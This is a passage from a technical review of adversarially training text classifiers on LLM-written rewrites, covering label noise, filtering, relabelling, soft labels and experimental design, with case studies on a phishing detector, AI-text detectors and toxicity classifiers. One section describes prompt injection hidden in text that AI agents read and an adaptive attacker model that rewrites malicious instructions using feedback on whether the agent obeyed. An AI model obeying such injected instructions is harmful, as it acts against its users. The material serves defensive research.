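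A2T, which trains on attacks against the classifier, did not have this drawback with BERT, and antonym attacks on the Quora questions became less successful. With RoBERTa, a related model, they became only one or two points more successful. Adversarial training therefore does not always cause the trade-off. SAFER's replacements also came from word vectors, which often place opposites close together, so some of its "synonyms" may have changed the correct label. If so, label noise caused part of the trade-off.

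The balanced method makes two altered versions of each text x: a synonym version, xₛ, and an antonym version, xₐ. In its more successful form, it adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ)).

Here d is the distance between the classifier's internal representations of two texts, and m is a chosen margin. The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. This trains the classifier to treat synonyms as similar and antonyms as different. The drawback is that synonym attacks succeeded two to three times as often as with SAFER.

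### PP3D's training mix

Each epoch (pass through the training data) of PP3D's adversarial training uses 10,000 unaltered pairs of a screenshot and its text, plus 2,000 altered pairs from each of the five levels. Levels 4 and 5, which invert or garble the meaning, make up 20% of the 20,000 pairs.

For a text-only classifier, many of those 4,000 labels would be wrong. With the invented shares from the first table, 2,800 labels would be wrong at levels 4 and 5, and 380 at the other three levels. The noise rate would be 15.9%, lower than 26.5% because the mix has as many unaltered pairs as rewrites.

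For PP3D, the scam label can be kept because the screenshot still shows the scam. But the text in some training examples now contradicts the label, and the classifier can fit those examples by giving text less weight. This helps if attackers can make the text-recognition program misread a page, but hurts if a scam page looks ordinary and only its wording shows that it is a scam.

A developer could check how much the detector still uses the text by replacing it with text from a harmless page and leaving the screenshots unchanged. If the swap lowers detection much less after adversarial training than before, the detector has learned to rely less on text.

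As with synonym replacement, the developer should alter harmless pages too, so that garbled text does not itself become a sign of a scam.

### Dropping, filtering and down-weighting

The simplest remedy is to drop the strongest levels. In the invented example, dropping levels 4 and 5 removes 1,400 wrong labels but also 600 valid rewrites, some of which may be among the most useful.

A judge model can filter the rewrites individually. Suppose that it rejects 80% of the invalid rewrites and 10% of the valid ones:

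| Rewrites used | Texts left, with originals | Wrong labels | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five levels | 6,000 | 1,590 | 26.5% |
| All five levels, filtered | 4,387 | 318 | 7.2% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 4,000 | 190 | 4.75% |
| Levels 1 to 3, filtered | 3,567 | 38 | 1.1% |

Dropping two levels gives a lower noise rate than filtering all five, and it takes no extra work. Filtering the remaining levels as well is better still, but *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) warns that strict filters leave safe but similar examples, while loose ones let in wrong labels.

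Down-weighting keeps every rewrite but makes doubtful ones count for less. If each level's weight is the share of its rewrites that are valid, level 1 gets 0.99 and level 5 gets 0.10. Wrong labels then make up 11.5% of the total weight, down from 26.5%. This is less effective than dropping levels 4 and 5, because weighting a whole level treats its valid and invalid rewrites alike.

Training can also give each text its own weight. Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, measured how far generated texts were from real examples of their class in a sentence encoder's vector space. They kept the closer texts and used the resulting scores as training weights. Their method beat SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, by 2.61 percentage points on average. But they were adding examples to small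 data sets, and the method may suit adversarial training less well. An inverted scam can stay very close to its original in vector space, while a valid but unusual rewrite may be far from every known scam.

### Relabelling

A judge model can also assign a new label to each rewrite, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose it labels 10% of texts wrongly at every level. Relabelling all the rewrites in the invented example would lower the noise rate from 26.5% to 8.3%. But if the developer had already dropped levels 4 and 5, relabelling the rest would raise the rate from 4.75% to 7.5%. A developer should therefore relabel only the levels where the copied labels are wrong more often than the judge's.

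In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had language models change texts just enough to alter the correct label, then had judge models relabel the results. Even the best judge's estimate of how many labels had changed differed from that of human readers by 22.78% on average. Judges matched people most often when they came from a different model family than the rewriting model and had no extra training on the data set. A BERT model trained on the news data was among the best at classifying ordinary news but was often a poor judge of rewrites.

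They then trained new BERT classifiers on 500 originals plus their relabelled rewrites, using 35 combinations of rewriting model and judge. For news topics, accuracy on ordinary test items rose from 76.6% with the originals alone to between 77.4% and 88.1% with the rewrites added. Some of this gain may come from having more training texts. On a small set of rewrites labelled by people, accuracy fell from 30.7% to between 23.5% and 30.1%. For film reviews, accuracy rose on both tests with all 35 combinations.

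The human labels in that study are not fully reliable either. One rewrite turned a baseball report into a story about a pitcher who "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" to end a losing streak in the stock market. It is unclear whether this is sports or business news, so a developer would do better to drop such a text than relabel it.

Other recent work studies language models that label existing texts without rewriting them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, found that the errors in these labels are also systematic and mostly confuse related classes. Their method looks for likely true labels among similar texts and improved BERT classifiers by 7.2% to 7.3% on average. It may work poorly on rewrites, because the texts most similar to an inverted scam are probably its original and the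 other rewrites, which all have the same copied label. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) uses GPT-4o to relabel doubtful texts, and trains with a loss function that tolerates errors because some of the new labels are still wrong.

### Soft labels and loss correction

A soft label gives each class a probability instead of naming one class. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training needs soft labels because even a slight alteration can make an example more ambiguous. If 10% of careful readers would label each rewrite differently from its original, copying the original labels is like mislabelling at least 10% of the rewrites.

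They calculate the soft label of an altered example x′ as

λf(x′) + (1 − λ)y,

where f(x′) is an earlier classifier's probabilities, y is the copied label and λ sets the balance. If the earlier classifier gives a rewrite a 60% chance of being a scam and λ is 0.8, the new label is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%, or 68% scam. On small photographs, accuracy under attack with ordinary labels peaked at 47.4% and fell to 41.4% by the end of training. With soft labels, it ended at 48.8%.

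This method may not fix inverted texts. The earlier classifier also learned from copied labels, so if most inverted scams in its training data were labelled as scams, it will probably rate inverted scams as likely scams. Human votes would avoid this problem, but people would have to read every text.

Loss correction adjusts training for known labelling error rates. For example, say 30% of harmless texts are labelled as scams and all scams are labelled correctly. If the classifier gives a text a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that its label says "scam" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. Training compares the label with this 37% instead of the classifier's 10%, so a wrong scam label has less influence.

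Loss correction usually assumes one error rate for each class, but in a graded scheme the rate depends heavily on the level. A developer who has audited every level could use a separate rate for each, but the gains may still be small. Zhu and colleagues tested several methods for handling noisy labels, including loss correction with the true error rates. The best method improved accuracy by less than 4% with random errors and less than 1.5% with systematic ones.

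### Using inverted texts as examples of the other class

If careful readers agree that a rewrite has turned a scam into a harmless message, the developer can keep the rewrite and label it harmless instead of discarding it. The training set then contains pairs of texts that differ in words such as "infected" and "protected" and have different labels, so the classifier has to learn which words change the class. This directly counteracts excessive invariance.

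Most of the work is in checking the labels. An inverted message may still contain a scammer's phone number, and garbled level 5 text may belong to neither class. The developer should also include scams made by slightly changing harmless messages. Otherwise, the classifier could learn that any text that seems to have been rewritten by a language model is harmless. For a detector like PP3D, the developer should label an inverted text harmless only if its screenshot is harmless too.

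## Does training on rewrites make classifiers more robust?

Training on rewrites usually makes a classifier much better at handling similar rewrites. Studies have also found gains against an unfamiliar rewriting model and against an attacker who adapts to the retrained classifier, although the second gain came with a drawback. Training on paraphrases has done little to stop other kinds of attack, such as typos or inserted sentences.

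### PP3D before and after

King and colleagues tested PP3D at all five levels, retrained it on a mix of unaltered and altered pages, and tested it again. The table shows the share of 500 scam pages that the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate. The second column shows the most that any pixel's brightness could change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Level | Pixel change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
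| Unaltered | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 81.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 56.4% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 4.0% | 99.4% |

At level 5, the detector caught 20 of the 500 pages before retraining and 497 after. Retraining clearly helped against this set of attacks, but several features of the test make it hard to tell how much the rewritten text contributed.

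The main problem is that every altered text came with an altered screenshot. The image attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error. It had full access to the image half of the detector, while gpt-4.1-mini wrote its texts without feedback. The images may therefore have caused most of the missed scams, and retraining may mainly have made the detector more robust to pixel noise. Altering only the text in one test and only the image in another would separate the two effects.

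Before retraining, the detector missed 92 of the 500 pages at level 2, even though it had already trained on Llama's synonyms. The text changes at that level are mostly typos and light paraphrases. Either training on the synonyms gave little protection or the pixel noise outweighed it. King and colleagues did not report results for a detector trained without the synonyms.

gpt-4.1-mini wrote the rewrites for both training and testing from the same prompt, so the detector could learn patterns specific to that model, such as the typos it makes most often. The test pages could also come from scam campaigns in the training data, in which case the retrained detector may have learned from an altered version of almost the same page. King and colleagues had harder tests available, including pages from new campaigns, but did not report using them for the retrained detector.

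They also did not report testing the retrained detector against attacks adapted to it. PGD noise is designed for one particular classifier, so noise computed for the old detector may not work on the new one, and the paper does not say whether they recomputed it. They also did not let a rewriting model search for texts that the retrained detector misses, so the 99.4% may not hold against an attacker who studies the new version.

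### The shortcut when only one class changes

King and colleagues do not say whether they altered harmless pages as well as scams. They made synonym replacements only for scams, so they may have altered only scams here too. If so, the detector could have learned to detect signs of alteration instead of signs of a scam.

Half of PP3D's training pairs are altered. If all of those are scams, noise and garbled words identify a scam every time, and the detector can label that half correctly without learning what a scam is. Testing it on altered scams and unaltered harmless pages rewards the same shortcut, as these invented results show:

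| Pages flagged | Detector that recognises scams | Detector that recognises alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scams | 99% | 99% |
| Unaltered harmless pages | 1% | 1% |
| Altered harmless pages | 2% | 95% |

The two detectors differ only in the last row. In use, the second detector would flag harmless pages that have compressed images, or small print that Tesseract misreads.

PP3D's results weakly suggest this shortcut. The retrained detector caught 497 scam pages at level 5 and 491 at level 4, and a detector that reacts to noise would do best where the noise is strongest. However, a difference of six pages could easily be chance.

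The remedy is to alter both classes with the same model and prompt, and in the same proportions. This is easy for typos and light paraphrases. Stronger rewrites need more care, because inserting misleading text could turn a harmless page into a scam.

### Paraphrases by an unfamiliar model

Zhao and colleagues tested whether training on one model's paraphrases helps with another's. Their detector sorts texts into four classes: human-written, lightly edited by AI, heavily edited by AI, and fully AI-written. They trained one version on ordinary examples, a second with DIPPER paraphrases added, and a third that also included texts paraphrased twice. GPT-5.1 rewrote texts for testing only. These are the accuracies on news, with GPT-4o as the model that had edited or written the texts:

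| Test set | No paraphrases in training | One round | One and two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unparaphrased texts | 98.1% | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| With one-round paraphrases added | 76.9% | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| With both rounds added | 66.5% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.1 rewrites | 62.1% | 86.9% | 87.2% |

The second and third test sets also contain the unparaphrased texts, so overall accuracy on these sets understates the improvement on paraphrased texts. The published figures imply that accuracy on the one-round paraphrases alone rose from about 49% to 90%.

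Training on a second round of paraphrasing added almost nothing to accuracy. On texts paraphrased twice, the classifier trained on one round labeled about 90% correctly, and the one trained on both rounds about 89%. The percentages for GPT-5.1's rewrites are consistent with a test set of 359 texts, so the second round led to only one more correct label there. When Claude Sonnet 4 had edited or written the texts, accuracy on GPT-5.1's rewrites rose from 49.0% to 81.3% with one round, then fell to 79.1% with two.

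A developer may not need many paraphrases either. In the test with one-round paraphrases, adding a quarter of them to the training data raised accuracy from 76.9% to 90.8%, and adding the rest raised it only to 94.8%.

Training on paraphrases reduced accuracy on unparaphrased text only slightly. With GPT-4o's texts, the classifier got two more answers right on the unparaphrased set after training with one round of paraphrases and six fewer after two rounds, which is little more than chance might produce.

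Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only the three classes with AI involvement, which was reasonable because a human-written text is no longer purely human after a machine has reworded it. However, this lets the detector recognise those three classes as a group by the traces that the paraphraser, DIPPER, leaves in the text. The detector can't use these traces to tell the three classes apart, so they cannot explain the whole gain.

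A text that GPT-4o had lightly edited kept the "lightly edited" label even after DIPPER had replaced about 60% of its words, though many readers would say that AI had now heavily edited it. The detector is therefore learning to work out how much AI was involved before the paraphrase, which is a narrower skill than the class names suggest.

### An attacker who adapts

Liu and colleagues ran the kind of retest that is missing for PP3D. Their detector protects AI agents, programs that use tools such as email and banking services on a user's behalf. Attackers can hide instructions in the text an agent reads, and the detector deletes sentences that seem to contain such instructions.

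For training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash paraphrased each malicious instruction in seven styles, with three rewrites per style. It paraphrased none of the harmless sentences, but a language model had written those too, so machine-written style alone would not have identified the malicious class. The training loss was

αL(paraphrased) + (1 − α)L(original),

where L is the average error on each set and α is the weight given to the paraphrases. For testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each instruction over six rounds. After every attempt, it received feedback on whether the protected agent had carried out the instruction. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini as the agent on two benchmarks. "Tasks" is the share of the user's tasks completed when there was no attack, and "attacks" is the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

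| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| α = 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| α = 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| α = 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

On AgentDojo, a weight of 0.01 halved the attack success rate and lowered the task completion rate by about seven points. On AgentDyn, which has longer and more complicated tasks, a weight of 0.05 made the agent nearly useless. The low attack rates at the bottom of the table are therefore weak evidence of robustness, since an agent that can't finish its user's tasks will probably fail at the attacker's tasks too.

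The paraphrases account for only part of the drop in completed tasks. On AgentDyn, completed tasks fell from 36.7% with the original detector (α = 0) to 27.8% at α = 0.001, where the paraphrases had almost no weight in training. All the detectors with α above 0 also had three more passes of training than the original. Those extra passes, or random differences between training runs, probably caused much of this first drop. A detector with the same extra training and no paraphrases would have been a better baseline.

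Liu and colleagues' results at other thresholds suggest that retraining on one class did more than make the detector flag more of everything, which a developer could achieve more easily by lowering the threshold. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 7.3% of the time when the original detector's threshold was halved from 0.5 to 0.25, compared with 3.8% after retraining with a weight of 0.01. On AgentDyn, the lower threshold was worse than retraining on both measures, with 18.3% of tasks completed and 6.9% of attacks succeeding.

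The wording of the paraphrases may matter less than it seems. In another version, Liu and colleagues changed the numbers that represent each malicious sentence instead of writing new text. With a weight of 0.01, the agent completed 49.4% of tasks on AgentDojo and 4.2% of attacks succeeded, almost the same as with paraphrases. Across their experiments, though, paraphrases usually kept the agent somewhat more useful.

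### Training on word swaps

Xu and colleagues' SP-Defense trains classifiers on texts with one word changed. On four data sets, it improved ρ, their measure of resistance to such changes, by 14.6% for BERT and 13.9% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It also reduced the success of SP-Attack by 30.4% for BERT and 21.2% for DistilBERT. SP-Attack also changes one word, so the training closely matched the test.

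SP-Defense also weakened attacks that can change several words. This is better evidence of robustness, but such attacks often succeed by replacing a single word, so some of their rewrites were also close to the training examples.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, measured the drawbacks of this kind of training more fully. They attacked toxicity classifiers with word substitutions chosen using the classifiers' gradients, then retrained the classifiers on three unaltered texts for every attacked one. Jigsaw is a set of comments written by people, and ToxiGen is a set of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3.

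| Data and classifier | Unaltered texts: before | After | Attacked texts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, BERT | 94.9% | 88.7% | 0.0% | 65.8% |
| Jigsaw, RoBERTa | 94.5% | 83.6% | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| ToxiGen, BERT | 82.3% | 82.9% | 0.2% | 45.3% |
| ToxiGen, RoBERTa | 86.2% | 86.5% | 0.0% | 58.9% |

The losses on Jigsaw left both retrained classifiers less accurate on the unaltered test than a program that calls every comment harmless. Only 7.9% of the comments in that test were toxic, so such a program would have scored 92.1%. Both classifiers made more errors than there were toxic comments, so they must have flagged some harmless ones.

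The gains on attacked texts are probably exaggerated. Furniturewala and Zubiaga kept only the attacks that had fooled the original classifier, so its accuracy on them was bound to be near zero. Another classifier trained in the ordinary way would get many of them right, since attacks built for one classifier often fail on others. A fair comparison would use a second ordinary classifier, trained from a different random starting point and scored on the same attacks.

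Retraining hurt the classifiers on Jigsaw but not on ToxiGen, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga link this difference to attention heads, the small components that pass information between words. The Jigsaw classifiers relied heavily on one of their 144 heads, while the ToxiGen classifiers relied on theirs more evenly. The researchers suggest that retraining disrupts a classifier more when it depends so heavily on a single head. On Jigsaw, switching off the two most vulnerable heads gave 66.0% and 73.1% accuracy on attacked texts and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by less than one point. On ToxiGen, retraining was clearly better than switching off heads.

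### Paraphrase training against other attacks

The weakest results come from a study that trained models on paraphrases and tested them on something else. Tamber and colleagues trained three kinds of scoring model: retrievers, which find passages for a search; rerankers, which reorder those passages; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. They used Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, to paraphrase the training texts.

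They then attacked the models with small edits and with inserted sentences. The last column of the table gives results for models trained on the same kind of attack they were tested on.

| Model and measure | Ordinary training | Paraphrases | Same kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever: edits needed | 63 | 62 | 161 |
| Reranker: edits needed | 122 | 114 | 270 |
| Reward model: edits needed | 98 | 128 | 256 |
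| Retriever: insertions that worked | 31.2% | 29.6% | 10.2% |
| Reranker: insertions that worked | 21.1% | 21.1% | 0.2% |
| Reward model: insertions that worked | 2.33% | 2.23% | 0.03% |

The first three rows give the average number of character and word edits before an attack succeeded, so higher is better. Paraphrase training helped the reward model a little but made the reranker slightly easier to attack, so Tamber and colleagues left paraphrases out of their final combined method. They never attacked the models with paraphrases, so their results don't show whether paraphrase training protects against paraphrase attacks.

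Other kinds of training did not transfer reliably either. Training the reranker on small edits more than doubled the number of edits needed to fool it, but inserted sentences then fooled it slightly more often, 23.0% of the time instead of 21.1%. Training on a mix of small edits, insertions and changes to the models' internal numbers gave the best protection overall.

### Does ordinary accuracy improve too?

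A classifier can become more accurate on ordinary text without becoming harder to fool. Most comparisons of augmentation methods measure only accuracy on ordinary text, so a good result in one is not evidence of robustness.

Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared eleven augmentation methods on seven data sets, with five training runs for each combination. The methods included synonym swaps, back-translation, paraphrases by Llama 3.1 8B, and a simpler method called EmbSMOTE. EmbSMOTE picks a point between two examples of the same class in a sentence encoder's vector space, then adds the nearest real training text from that class, so it only chooses which existing examples to repeat.

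None of the methods based on language models did significantly better than EmbSMOTE, and some did worse. The gap widened as the classes became more unequal in size. On a data set with 28 emotions, the gap reached about 0.063 in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The variety of the added wording was almost uncorrelated with the classifier's score. Scores were lower when the language models made texts longer or made the classes more equal in size.

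These were small language models, and a larger one might write better examples, but Inoshita repeated one of the more elaborate methods with Qwen3-8B and again found no advantage over EmbSMOTE. The paper also cites an earlier comparison by Cegin and colleagues, in which language models helped only when there were very few starting examples.

Radliński and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the five rarest emotions in a set of Reddit comments, which had between 75 and 291 examples each. Paraphrasing and back-translation worked about as well as, or better than, asking GPT to invent new examples. But simple copying, which had worked for DistilBERT, also worked for LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder that they tuned as a classifier. Copying raised the F1 score on the rare emotions from 0.211 to 0.330, while the score on the other emotions fell from 0.522 to 0.509.

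GPT-4's paraphrases changed the text more than its back-translations did. On average, the paraphrases shared about 18% of their distinct words with the originals, and the back-translations about 42%. Training on paraphrases should therefore prepare a classifier for a wider range of wording, though with more risk of changing the label. This remains a guess, because neither study tested its classifiers against adversarial attacks.

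### Why the results differ

The kind of change seems to matter more than which model made it. Zhao and colleagues trained on DIPPER's paraphrases and found a large gain on GPT-5.1's rewrites, and Liu and colleagues trained on DeepSeek's paraphrases and found some protection against Gemini's. In both cases, the training and test rewrites changed the wording but kept the message. The edits and insertions that Tamber and colleagues tested exploit other weaknesses. For example, learning that "phone us" and "call us" mean the same thing does not teach a classifier to ignore an irrelevant sentence.

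The training loss is another likely reason. Most of these studies gave each rewrite the original's label and penalised wrong answers. Tamber and colleagues instead penalised differences between the scores of a text and its paraphrase. If s is the model's score, x the text, x′ its paraphrase and w a chosen weight, the extra penalty is

w(s(x) − s(x′))².

This rewards consistency, even when both scores are wrong. If a retriever gives an irrelevant passage and its paraphrase the same high score, the penalty is zero. For small edits, they used a different penalty, which applied only when an edit raised the score:

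w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))².

It directly opposes what the attacker is trying to do, which may be why it worked better.

The drawbacks of training on rewrites depend on the type of classifier. Liu and colleagues' detector uses a fixed sentence encoder, and training changes only a small network on top of it. If the encoder represents a malicious paraphrase and a harmless sentence almost identically, the small network has to flag both or neither. If training can change all of a classifier's layers, as it can with PP3D, the classifier has a better chance of learning to separate them. This may partly explain why PP3D caught more altered scams without catching fewer unaltered ones, although its ordinary test was also very easy.

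Stronger rewrites are not always better training material. Zhao and colleagues found that one round of paraphrasing was enough, and Liu and colleagues found that putting too much weight on paraphrases ruined the agent. Stronger rewrites are also more likely to have the wrong label, which may explain part of the loss on Jigsaw.

### What a convincing experiment would compare

A before-and-after test gives the rewrites credit for everything that changed between the two versions of the classifier, including extra training, extra examples and a new random starting point. A better experiment trains four versions from the same originals. Each gets the same number of additional texts and the same amount of training:

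| Version | Additional texts | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Copies of the originals | Extra training and repeated examples |
| B | Neutral paraphrases of both classes | The rewriting model's style |
| C | Adversarial rewrites of scams only | The one-class shortcut |
| D | Adversarial rewrites of both classes | (the method being tested) |

The tester sets each version's threshold so that it flags 1% of unaltered harmless texts, and keeps it there. Suppose the tests give these invented results:

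| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scams missed | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Rewritten scams missed, same model and prompt | 20% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Rewritten scams missed, new model and prompt | 22% | 11% | 7% | 8% |
| Scams missed after an adaptive attack | 70% | 56% | 51% | 43% |
| Rewritten harmless texts flagged | 5% | 2% | 30% | 2% |

The last row shows that C has largely learned to recognise rewriting, so its lead in the second row doesn't make it the best classifier. Version D is better, but most of its gain over A comes from paraphrasing in general. Neutral paraphrases cut the missed scams from 20% to 9%, and adversarial rewrites cut them by only another five points. An attacker who keeps trying would still get 43% of scams past D (fourth row).

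The adaptive attack has to start from scratch against every version, because reusing texts that fooled version A would make the other versions look more robust than they are, as in the Jigsaw results. The rewrites for the third row should come from a different company's model, because two models from the same developer may rewrite text in similar ways.

A detector that uses both text and images should be tested on four versions of each example: unaltered, with only the text altered, with only the image altered, and with both altered. Suppose PP3D had caught 95% of level 4 scams with only the text altered, but 58% with only the image altered. Its main weakness would then be altered images, and training on more text rewrites would be the wrong way to fix it.

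These rewrites also need to be checked for near-copies and wrong labels. If many rewritten scams in the training set are no longer scams, the wrong labels may make D do worse than B, even if harder examples would help when labeled correctly.

Each version needs several training runs, because results can differ between runs by more than the effect under study. Five runs of four versions would produce 20 classifiers. This is practical for a model as small as PP3D's, and all 20 can share the same few sets of rewrites. The adaptive attacks are likely to take more compute, since their texts cannot be reused. A developer with limited compute could run these attacks on one typical classifier from each version and use the prepared tests for the rest.
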